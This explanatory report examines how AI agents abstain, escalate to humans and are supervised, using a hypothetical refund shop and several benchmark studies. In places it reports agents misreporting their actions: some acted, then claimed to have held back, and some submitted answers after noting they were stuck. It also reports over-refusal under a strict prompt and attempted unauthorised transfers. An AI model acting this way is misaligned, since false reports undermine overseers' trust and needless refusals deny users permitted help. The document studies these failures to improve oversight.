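An agent could avoid every wrong refund by never paying one. The shop therefore has to weigh errors against abstentions, and the theory of selective prediction gives it a way to do so. Suppose the agent has a confidence score for each request and acts only when the score is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of requests on which it acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those requests. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the agent acts on request $x$ and 0 when it abstains, and $\ell(x)$ is 1 when its decision would be wrong and 0 when it would be right, then

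$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

where $E$ is the average over requests. A higher threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk, provided that the low scores fall on the requests the agent would get wrong. The plot of selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold is the risk–coverage curve.

The curve shows which combinations of errors and abstentions are available, but to choose among them the shop needs to know the costs of errors and abstentions. Under the standard rule, the agent acts only when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of abstaining. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in character recognition systems in 1970.

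Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $50, an abstention costs $5 in delay and staff time, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the agent's chance of being right is $p$, it should act when

$$(1-p)\times 50 < 5$$

which means when $p$ is above 90%. Compared with abstaining, a correct decision saves $5 and a wrong one costs an extra $45. The ratio is nine, the same penalty that Kalai and colleagues attach to a target of 90%.

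For example, an agent might apply the rule to 1,000 requests, on each of which it can either act or abstain. Its chance of being right is 98% on 600 of them, 92% on 200, 80% on 100 and 50% on the last 100.

| Acts when its chance of being right is at least | Coverage | Wrong actions | Selective risk | Total cost | Wrong actions if it abstained at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 12 | 2.0% | $2,600 | 59 |
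| 92% | 80% | 28 | 3.5% | $2,400 | 78 |
| 80% | 90% | 48 | 5.3% | $2,900 | 88 |
| 50% | 100% | 98 | 9.8% | $4,900 | 98 |

The cheapest policy acts on the requests at 92% and above and abstains on the rest, as the rule prescribes. A stricter policy would make fewer errors but cost $200 more. It would cut wrong actions from 28 to 12, saving $800, but add 200 abstentions, which cost $1,000.

A single threshold is too crude if the amounts vary. If a wrong refund costs $500 on a television and $10 on a phone case, the agent should act only above 99% for the television but can act above 50% for the phone case. The shop may want the threshold to rise with the amount, and should then expect more abstentions on expensive orders even when nothing is wrong.

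The rule also requires calibrated confidence scores, meaning scores that match how often the agent is right. If the agent is right only 85% of the time when its score is 95%, each such action costs $7.50 on average, more than the $5 cost of an abstention. The evidence on calibration is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which the confidence that models stated in words was of limited use. A refund decision looks more like the second case, so the shop should group audited requests by score and check how often the agent was right in each group.

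### Comparing abstention with chance

An agent that abstains more makes fewer wrong decisions simply because it makes fewer decisions. A fair test compares it with an agent that abstains on the same share of requests, picked at random, as the last column of the table does. At 80% coverage, random abstention would cut the wrong actions from 98 to about 78, leaving selective risk unchanged at 9.8%. The confidence threshold cuts them to 28. It therefore avoids 70 errors, about 20 through abstaining more often and the other 50 through abstaining on the right requests.

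Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran this comparison on a monitor that checks an agent's trace. The monitor makes the agent abstain if a second tool call fails or if its answer contains a number that no tool returned. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

The monitor abstained on 33.5% of the tasks. Abstaining at random at the same rate would have left 66.5% of the original errors, which is an error on 37.1% of all tasks. Only about 4 points of the 23-point drop in the error rate therefore came from choosing which tasks to abstain on.

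All of that advantage came from the rule about failed tool calls. Without the monitor, the agent was wrong on 85% of the tasks that this rule stopped, compared with 56% of all tasks. For the rule about numbers, the figure was 24%, which is worse than chance, partly because the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures.

Even the small advantage depended on how Gurram marked the answers. The first method looked for words from a reference text. A stricter one compared the tool calls and answers with what the tools should have returned. Under the stricter method, the monitor abstained on 186 tasks, of which the agent had got 100 wrong without it. Random abstention would have caught about 130. Some of the gap is noise, since two identical runs of the same model disagreed on about 15% of labels. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the monitor reduced hallucination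 on every tool-calling model, but Gurram withdrew that claim because the improvement reflected how many times the monitor abstained.

The study used older models and did not give them the format each tool required, which caused many of the failed calls. When Gurram supplied the formats, the failed-call rule fired on only 2.7% of traces. The result is therefore weak evidence about monitors in general, but one finding is a concern for the shop. When Gurram replaced a correct argument in a tool call with a plausible wrong one, such as another patient's number, the failed-call rule fired no more often than before. The rule would also miss a refund agent that looks up another customer's valid order number.

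The shop can run a version of this test on its own agent. It could replay 200 of the 600 abstained requests from the baseline week in a copy of the system that can't make payments, instruct the agent to decide each one, and have people check the decisions for errors. If the error rate is about the same as on completed requests, the abstentions are no better than random. If it is above 10%, they are worth their cost at the prices above. The result is an estimate, because the agent might have decided differently under its normal instructions, but the abstention rate alone doesn't measure whether the agent abstains on the right requests.

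### How well agents abstain in practice

A question-answering test like *AbstentionBench* can only measure whether a model gives an answer it should have withheld. An agent can also do damage before it stops. *AGENTABSTAIN*, the source of the travel-booking example, measures both problems with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task but not on the other, which is identical except for a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction in the request or a tool that no longer works. Some changes are visible from the start, while the agent can discover others only by using its tools.

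An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random could not exceed 25%. For tasks that involve changing something, such as sending money or deleting a file, a program checks the log to see whether the agent did it, and an LLM grader decides whether the final reply is an abstention. The grader alone scores tasks that only require information.

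Liu and colleagues tested 17 models:

- from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B
- from Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7
- from Google: Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- from Chinese developers: DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. On average, the models got 80.6% of tasks right when they should act, but only 59.1% when they should abstain. Only Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining than at acting.

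A model that completed the first task of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the second. Agents were also not noticeably more careful when a mistake would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of the tasks that only asked for information. This is probably the most troubling result for a shop that has just given its agent a payment tool, since people would naturally expect more caution there.

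Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst when their sources contradicted each other (28%). The refund agent, with its two conflicting order records, faced the second kind of problem.

When the agents should have abstained, their runs ended in four ways:

| Outcome | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | Withheld the action and said so | 59.9% |
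| Implicit abstention | Withheld the action but gave no sign that it had | 17.8% |
| No abstention | Went ahead with the task | 19.7% |
| Post-hoc abstention | Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

An implicit abstention does no direct damage, but a customer whose refund agent stops without saying so doesn't know to try again or ask for a person. Implicit abstentions made up 37.6% of these runs for Kimi K2.5 and 6.9% for Opus 4.7. Giving agents half credit for implicit abstentions barely changed the ranking.

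Post-hoc abstention is rare overall but the most dangerous of the four. GPT-5.1 did it in about one in ten runs where the task involved changing something. The shop can find this and other mismatches by comparing replies with payment records.

In cases where the problem could be found only through a tool, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already revealed it. More thorough lookups would therefore fix only some of the errors, and a rule in the payment tool that blocks payment when two records conflict may help more.

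Some models appeared to show restraint only because their actions happened to fail. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account, and the transfer failed only because the account held $4,825.33. If the shop's bank rejects an agent's payment in the same way, the agent has not abstained, and the trace should record an attempted payment.

Liu and colleagues ran each task once for the main results, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. When they ran GPT-5.5 three times, its result changed on 16.2% of the tasks where it should abstain and on 9.6% of those where it should act. The simulated environments were also simpler than most real systems.

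Newer models don't necessarily abstain better. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 74% to 87% on tasks that called for action but fell from 70% to 61% on tasks that called for abstention. DeepSeek's two models show the same pattern. The newer Claude and Gemini models did abstain better, but they were also larger (Opus and Pro, compared with Haiku and Flash), so size may explain some of the improvement. A shop that moves to a new model should retest how well it abstains, even if the new model completes more tasks.

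Instructions can quickly change the balance between answering and not answering. Liu and colleagues added a strict paragraph to the instructions of three models, telling them to check that a request was clear, consistent and possible, and to refuse or ask for clarification if it was not.

| Model | Instructions | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
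| Gemini 3 Flash | Original | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Original | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

(The original scores differ by a few tenths from the main results because this analysis excluded slightly different runs.)

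The two models that had been too ready to act improved greatly. Gemini 3 Flash beat the best score in the main test, though the researchers knew what the benchmark contained when they wrote the paragraph. Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the same paragraph made it refuse so many legitimate tasks that its overall score fell. In terms of selective prediction, the paragraph moved Opus 4.7's threshold but hardly changed its ability to tell good requests from bad ones.

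The shop could build a small set of such pairs from its own cases. Both requests in a pair might concern the same broken kettle, but the first would have a clear order record and the second would have two records that disagree. By running the pairs after every change to the instructions, the shop would see whether the agent abstains more because its judgment has improved or because it now refuses more of everything.

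## How requests reach a human and what happens there

In the shop's baseline week, 900 of the 10,000 requests went to a human. That 9% combines choices made by the agent, by whoever wrote the shop's rules and by customers, and any of them can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the 900 break down like this:

| What started the escalation | Example | Escalations | Share of all requests |
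|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | It finds two order records that disagree | 400 | 4% |
| A fixed rule | The refund is above the agent's limit | 300 | 3% |
| The customer | "Can I talk to someone?" | 200 | 2% |

The agent's escalation rate measures how readily the model hands a case to a human, which depends on its training and instructions. The rate for fixed rules measures how many requests meet a condition. If the shop's prices go up, more refunds will cross a fixed limit even though the agent works as before. The customers' rate measures how many customers want a human and manage to ask for one. It falls when the agent gets better, but it also falls when the shop moves the "talk to a person" button to the bottom of a help page.

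The shop also needs a rule for what counts as a transfer. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into checks that a program can run, includes such a rule for customer-service replies. A reply counts if it connects the customer to a live person, opens a ticket for a human, says a human will get in touch, or gives a link it describes as immediate live chat. A reply that only gives a phone number, an email address or a general support page doesn't count, because the customer has to start again. Under this rule, a refund agent that writes "please call us" has abstained rather than transferred the customer.

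What happens after the transfer seems to depend on what caused it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report an experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. The company randomly chose which of 647 service workers would supervise an AI agent on standard chats, while the rest handled every chat themselves. A monitoring program could hand a chat to the supervisor, or the supervisor could step in unprompted. The researchers compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone:

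| Why a human took over | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program found the issue was beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

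Workers who took over a frustrated customer's chat replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the program detected frustration late in the chat, when little could still be done to help. That is plausible, but the random assignment applied to workers, not to reasons for escalation. Some of those customers might have been unhappy whoever served them, and matching on the details of a chat can't fully remove that difference. Even so, the shop has good reason to log both when in a conversation each transfer happens and what triggered it.

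### Escalation precision and recall

The shop can't tell from a 9% escalation rate whether the right 900 requests reached a human. To find out, it has to define which requests need a human. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which uses simulated customers to test agents, calls a transfer unnecessary when the agent could have completed or refused the request itself. In one of its examples, the agent explains why it can't change a refund to a gift card, then transfers the customer anyway.

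Suppose staff apply this definition to the 900 escalations and find that 630 needed a human. Escalation precision is the share of escalations that were needed:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{630}{900} = 70\%$$

Precision differs by route. Suppose 280 of the agent's 400 transfers were needed (70%), along with 250 of the 300 started by rules (83%) and 100 of the 200 started by customers (50%). The figure for rules is misleadingly high because 240 of those 300 requests were refunds above the agent's limit, which count as needed only because the agent has no authority to pay them. The other 60 came from a filter for words such as "lawyer", and only 10 needed a human. The 50% for customers isn't a fault to correct, at least not by refusing people who ask for a human.

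Escalation recall is the share of requests needing a human that actually reached one. The shop can't calculate it from escalations alone, because the missed cases are among the requests that the agent handled by itself. Suppose people audit a random 500 of the 8,500 completed requests and decide that 5 should have gone to a human. That is 1%, or about 85 in the whole week, so

$$\text{recall} = \frac{630}{630+85} = \frac{630}{715} = 88\%$$

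The estimate is rough because finding 5 cases in 500 is consistent with about 28 to 197 missed escalations in the week, or recall between 76% and 96%. It also leaves out the 600 abstentions. If a human could have settled half of them, the shop missed another 300 cases and recall drops to 62%.

The 270 unnecessary escalations cost $1,080, at $4 of staff time each. The 85 missed escalations cost $4,250 if each led to a wrong refund that lost the shop $50. The shop should therefore accept some loss of precision to gain recall, as long as it has the staff.

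### Do agents ask for help at the right time?

Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained one function to make predictions and another to decide whether to use each prediction or leave the case to a human expert. The system learns from the expert's past decisions, so it can take the expert's weaknesses into account. If the shop's staff are no better than the agent at judging whether a kettle arrived broken, sending them the case has no benefit.

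An agent built on a general-purpose language model usually has no such training on the shop's own staff, so it relies on its instructions and whatever habits the model picked up. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested those habits on 300 coding and database tasks. In each task, people had planted three to five "blockers", which were missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question another language model, which played a colleague and gave the missing fact only if the question was about a real blocker.

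Most blockers became apparent only after the agent had started work. When given only the description of a database task, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database.

The benchmark measures question precision (the share of questions that target a real blocker) and blocker recall (the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking). It combines them as

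$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Asking about everything lowers this score. If an agent resolves four of five blockers but asks 50 questions, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The results on database tasks in April 2026 were poor. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts:

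| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Blocker recall | Question precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model solved more than 9.4% of coding tasks when it had to ask for missing information. The GPT models mostly failed to notice that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

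Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-5.4 at 9.7%. These scores appear to be the share of tasks solved. Opus 4.6's score has risen from 24% to 38%, so the test conditions may also have changed. But an agent can't solve a task without resolving every blocker, so the best models must now be finding most of them. The share of tasks solved doesn't measure how many needless questions the models ask, and those would take up staff time at the refund shop.

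Training probably explains some of the progress. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. They also rewarded it for the share of blockers it found. Both precision and recall improved, and training on database tasks helped with coding tasks too.

Models vary widely in how readily they escalate, even when they come from the same company. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model saw a hint and how often that hint was right, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the hint accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was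 above 100%, meaning the fitted line predicted that the model would escalate more often than not even with a perfect hint.

A shop that replaced one of these models with another could see its escalation rate multiply even if its customers stayed the same. Telling the models how much worse a wrong answer is than an escalation helped, mainly when they also reasoned more. When GPT-5-mini was told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation and was given more room to reason, it chose correctly between acting and escalating 87% of the time, up from 65%. These were mostly small models making simple decisions, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to a refund agent. The shop could still detect a jump in its escalation rate before switching by replaying old requests through the new model.

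### When the staff run out of hours

An escalation helps only if somebody has time for it. Suppose each one takes 12 minutes on average and the shop has 200 staffed hours a week, enough for 1,000 cases. The baseline's 900 escalations use 180 of those hours. If escalations rise to 1,100, they need

$$\frac{1{,}100 \times 12}{60} = 220 \text{ hours}$$

and the backlog grows by 100 cases a week. After five weeks, 500 cases are waiting, and a new one sits for half a week before anyone opens it. With 10,000 requests a week, the limit is an escalation rate of 10%, only one point above the baseline. A busier shop could hit it with no change in the rate at all, since 9% of 12,000 requests is 1,080. For this reason the shop should report the hours needed and the age of the oldest waiting case next to the percentage.

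Total waiting time grows faster than the backlog. If staff clear one case per period, the cases in a queue of 100 wait a total of 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 periods, and those in a queue of 200 wait 20,100, about four times as many.

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) brought queues into the theory, using content moderation as its example. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how the best decision changes with the backlog. If $b$ cases are waiting, $M(b)$ is the full cost of adding another and $c_e$ is the cost of an error, then the system should hand over a request only when its chance of being right is below

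$$1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}$$

At the shop's prices of $50 for an error and $5 for a handover (staff time and delay), the threshold is still 90% when there is no queue. If the queue is long enough that each new case also delays other customers at a cost of $10, $M(b)$ is $15 and the threshold falls to 70%. The agent should then act on some requests that it would hand over if there were no queue.

That conclusion may not hold for payments, because the model assumes that the experts are always right and that the system can only answer or defer. A refund agent can also hold the money, and IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no supervisor is reachable.

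Saketos and colleagues also address a problem for any shop that learns mainly from escalations. A human checks only the requests that the agent hands over, so if the agent becomes too confident about one kind of request and stops handing those over, the shop no longer gets the evidence that would correct the overconfidence. Their algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, so it keeps handing requests over until it has enough reviews. The shop's random audit of completed requests serves the same purpose and is mathematically simpler.

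### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic, which sells agents, published the largest field study of these handovers, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026. The study draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from customers' own agents. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only individual tool calls from customers' agents. To protect privacy, a Claude model labelled the data, including how complex each task was and why work had stopped.

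On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. These were the most common reasons in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
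| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops have little to do with uncertainty. Offering a choice of approaches is often a courtesy to the user, so counting every pause would be a poor way to measure how often a task exceeds the agent's abilities.

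Supervision also changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, though the study mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder work, and the product requires approval until users change the default setting. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are probably also unusual in other ways.

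Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions alone could mean that people had stopped paying attention, but the rise in success is some evidence against that. However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while interventions are averaged over all sessions, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

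The study covers one provider, and Claude Code's users mostly write software, which is easier to test than a decision about a refund. Anthropic says Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study measures how often escalation happens, but not its precision or recall as defined for the refund agent.

### Checking the reviewers

Human review can fail as quietly as the agent. The override rate is one check on it. Suppose supervisors reject or change 12 of the 240 refunds held for approval in the baseline week, an override rate of 5%. If the agent proposed a wrong refund in 5% of cases, the supervisors caught every one. If it was wrong in 20% of cases and they caught only a quarter, the override rate would also be 5%:

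$$0.05 \times 1.00 = 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05$$

In the second case, 36 wrong refunds went out that week with a supervisor's approval.

The shop can tell the two apart by planting errors. It could add 40 fictitious refunds with known mistakes to the queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the supervisors stop. If they stop 10, their estimated catch rate is 25% and the agent's true error rate is about 20%. With only 40 planted cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 14% to 40%. The error rate estimate also assumes that supervisors never reject a correct refund and that the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones.

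Review time is easier to record. IMDA suggests tracking it alongside the override rate, because very quick reviews may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. For example, suppose four supervisors each review 60 of the held refunds. One typically takes ten seconds per case and overrides none, while the other three typically take two minutes and override 12 of their combined 180. If the faster supervisor were as strict as the others and got a similar mix of cases, the chance of no overrides in 60 would be about 2%. The chance that at least one of four equally strict supervisors would override none is about 6%, so the override figures alone are weak evidence. Combined with the ten-second reviews, they justify having someone else check a few of the same cases.

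A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but supervisors could meet it by leaving the window open.

### Targets that keep customers away from people

Companies often set a target for "containment", the share of requests that never reach a human. The refund agent's containment rate is 91%. If a manager wanted 94%, the agent could escalate only 600 requests a week. In the baseline week, 630 of the escalated requests needed a human, so even an agent that made no unnecessary transfers would have to keep 30 of those customers from reaching one. If the agent cut necessary and unnecessary escalations alike by a third, only 420 of the 715 requests that needed a human would reach one. Recall would fall from 88% to 59%, even though the agent would meet its containment target.

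Public bodies publish some of the clearest field figures on this problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) long judged its phone lines by a "Level of Service" measure, with a target of 85%. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an independent office within the IRS, reports that the IRS had met this target. In 2025 the IRS reported a level of 87%, but its employees answered only 32% of all calls, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress*.

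Both numbers can be right because they have different denominators. The measure left out calls to other phone lines, calls sent to automated answers and callers who hung up before they joined a queue (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2026). If 1,000 people call, 632 are excluded for these reasons and staff answer 320 of the remaining 368, the score is 87%. Sending more callers to automated answers can therefore raise the score even if staff answer no more calls.

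In the 2026 filing season, IRS employees answered 9.9 million of 48.1 million calls, or 21%, down from 25% the year before. The 25% and the 32% presumably cover different periods or phone lines. The IRS replaced Level of Service with another measure in January 2026.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found that the IRS had no performance measures for the chatbot and live chat used in tax collection (*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, 2026). The service was meant to direct people to online help so that they wouldn't phone. The IRS's reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once on a system that allows three. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) summarises the findings.

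The Taxpayer Advocate Service has asked the IRS to measure whether its chatbots and voicebots resolve people's problems. The IRS replies, in the Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, that it already surveys users on whether the bot was easy to use and helped with their issue. The Advocate answers that satisfaction surveys don't show why an interaction failed.

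The refund shop could report repeat contacts alongside its containment rate, though this would miss some of the harm. At Alibaba, customers who dealt only with the AI contacted the company again about as often as those who dealt with a person from the start, but they gave much lower ratings.

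## What a rising abstention or escalation rate indicates

If the refund agent's abstention rate rises from 6% to 8%, the natural explanation is that customers have started to send requests the agent can't handle, or that it has got worse at the old ones. AWS gives a slowly rising escalation rate as an example of a gradual change that monitoring should catch early. tianpan.co's *Escalation Rate Is the Eval Signal Your Offline Tests Missed* calls the rate at which users escape an agent "the most honest signal of agent capability". It argues that a company's tests contain only the problems somebody thought to include, so they miss others that customers bring. A product launch, a holiday deadline or a competitor's outage can change what people ask overnight. The escalation rate then moves at once, but the test score stays the same because the test set hasn't changed.

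Live traffic can contain new information that tests lack, but the escalation rate doesn't necessarily reflect it. A rise in the rate can serve as an early warning only if agents stop more often when requests are unfamiliar and the rate doesn't rise too often for other reasons.

### Do models abstain more on unfamiliar inputs?

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents a statistical test for detecting changes in the source of a classifier's inputs when the classifier answers "don't know" on some of them. The method calculates a bound on coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers, that holds with high probability as long as new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. If coverage in a recent window of inputs falls outside the bound, the source has probably changed. The test assumes that the classifier stays the same, but an agent's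 model and instructions often change. It also responds to any change in inputs that affects coverage, including a surge of marketplace orders that the refund agent has seen thousands of times.

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) tested models that predict a number together with an interval that should contain the true value. On six synthetic datasets, one such model gave reliable intervals only on the two whose test data resembled the training data. Adding a check that rejected inputs whose internal features were unlike those seen in training made the intervals almost perfectly reliable on all six. In one case, the check rejected nearly half of the inputs. Such a high rejection rate is a good early warning that the inputs have changed, but the check measured each input's distance from the training data and ignored the model's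 confidence.

The detector in *SIFT* (2026) also abstains roughly where it should. It judges whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, and it abstained on 51% of cases. It abstained disproportionately on long reasoning, on cases in a new language or from a new model, and on cases where the final answer was wrong. A rise in its abstention rate could therefore mean that cases had become less familiar, longer or harder, and the rate alone wouldn't show which.

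Other experiments found that abstention can fail just when it is needed. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models answered almost everything. On clear pictures, dropping the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. As conditions worsened, that benefit disappeared, and for a few models dropping those predictions lowered accuracy. Rescaling the confidence scores on clear pictures, a standard remedy, made no difference under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the models' own confidence could not reveal the change, and they suggest measuring how far an input lies from the training data instead. They used synthetic corruption and simple classifiers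 on top of fixed image models, so the figures don't carry over to language agents, but the failure also occurs outside satellite imagery. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that abstention got steadily worse at separating easy inputs from hard ones as inputs moved further from the training data, in tests that included corrupted photographs and cancer images from a different hospital system. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic changes in inputs, had already warned that such changes make it hard to keep abstention at a desired rate.

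The evidence on language models is less direct and mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues found near-perfect abstention on one set of questions with no known answer and almost none on a set of medical questions with missing details. The models could not answer some of the other questions from what they had learned before their training ended. On those, models that were better at answering were worse at abstaining. Agents can miss the problem in other ways too. A familiar name can suppress a model's default refusal, and the agents that Liu and colleagues tested often continued after a tool result had shown that they should stop.

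Suppose the shop starts to let customers pay in instalments, and 400 of the week's 10,000 requests concern such orders. The agent doesn't know whether to refund the full price or only what the customer has paid so far. If it treats these orders like standard ones and abstains on 5%, the week has 430 standard, 150 marketplace and 20 instalment abstentions. That makes 600, or 6% of requests, which is the baseline rate. If the agent completes the other 380 instalment requests and gets 30% of them wrong, the shop makes 114 wrong refunds while the abstention rate stays at 6%.

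### Other reasons the rate can rise

At least seven things can raise the rate when no request is unfamiliar:

| Cause | How it raises the rate | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| A changed mix of known requests | More requests of a kind that always had a high rate | The rate for each kind stays the same |
| A model or prompt update | The agent draws the line elsewhere | Old requests get new outcomes when replayed |
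| A broken tool or stale knowledge base | The agent lacks facts it used to have | Abstentions gather around one tool or document |
| A stricter policy | The agent follows an instruction to be more careful | Wrong refunds fall at the same time |
| Hostile traffic | People probe for payouts and the agent stops | A few accounts, or many messages with the same wording |
| A changed grader | The grader labels more replies as abstentions | Reason codes and payment records don't move |
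| Customers who ask for humans sooner | More escalations that customers start | Transfers come in the first or second message |

An abstention or escalation rate can rise for several reasons that don't involve a change in the agent's ability. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) attributes changes in agents' outputs to new model weights and prompt templates as well as to new data. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, treats the abstention rate as an operational signal. According to the proposal, too many abstentions may point to missing tools, gaps in the knowledge base, unclear policies or badly set limits on what the agent may do alone. The operator has to fix these problems, and a better model might not help.

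A small change to the prompt can raise the abstention rate sharply. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false logic questions, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points. An unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

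Ling and colleagues call this a bias and not an inability. That seems slightly too strong, because without the extra option the models got about 79% of all the questions right, so the ones they avoided were harder than average. Still, the questions were the same throughout. A refund decision is close to a true-or-false question, and the shop might see its abstention rate jump merely because it added "information missing" to the list of outcomes the agent can choose from. (With four-option multiple-choice questions, the extra option had little effect.)

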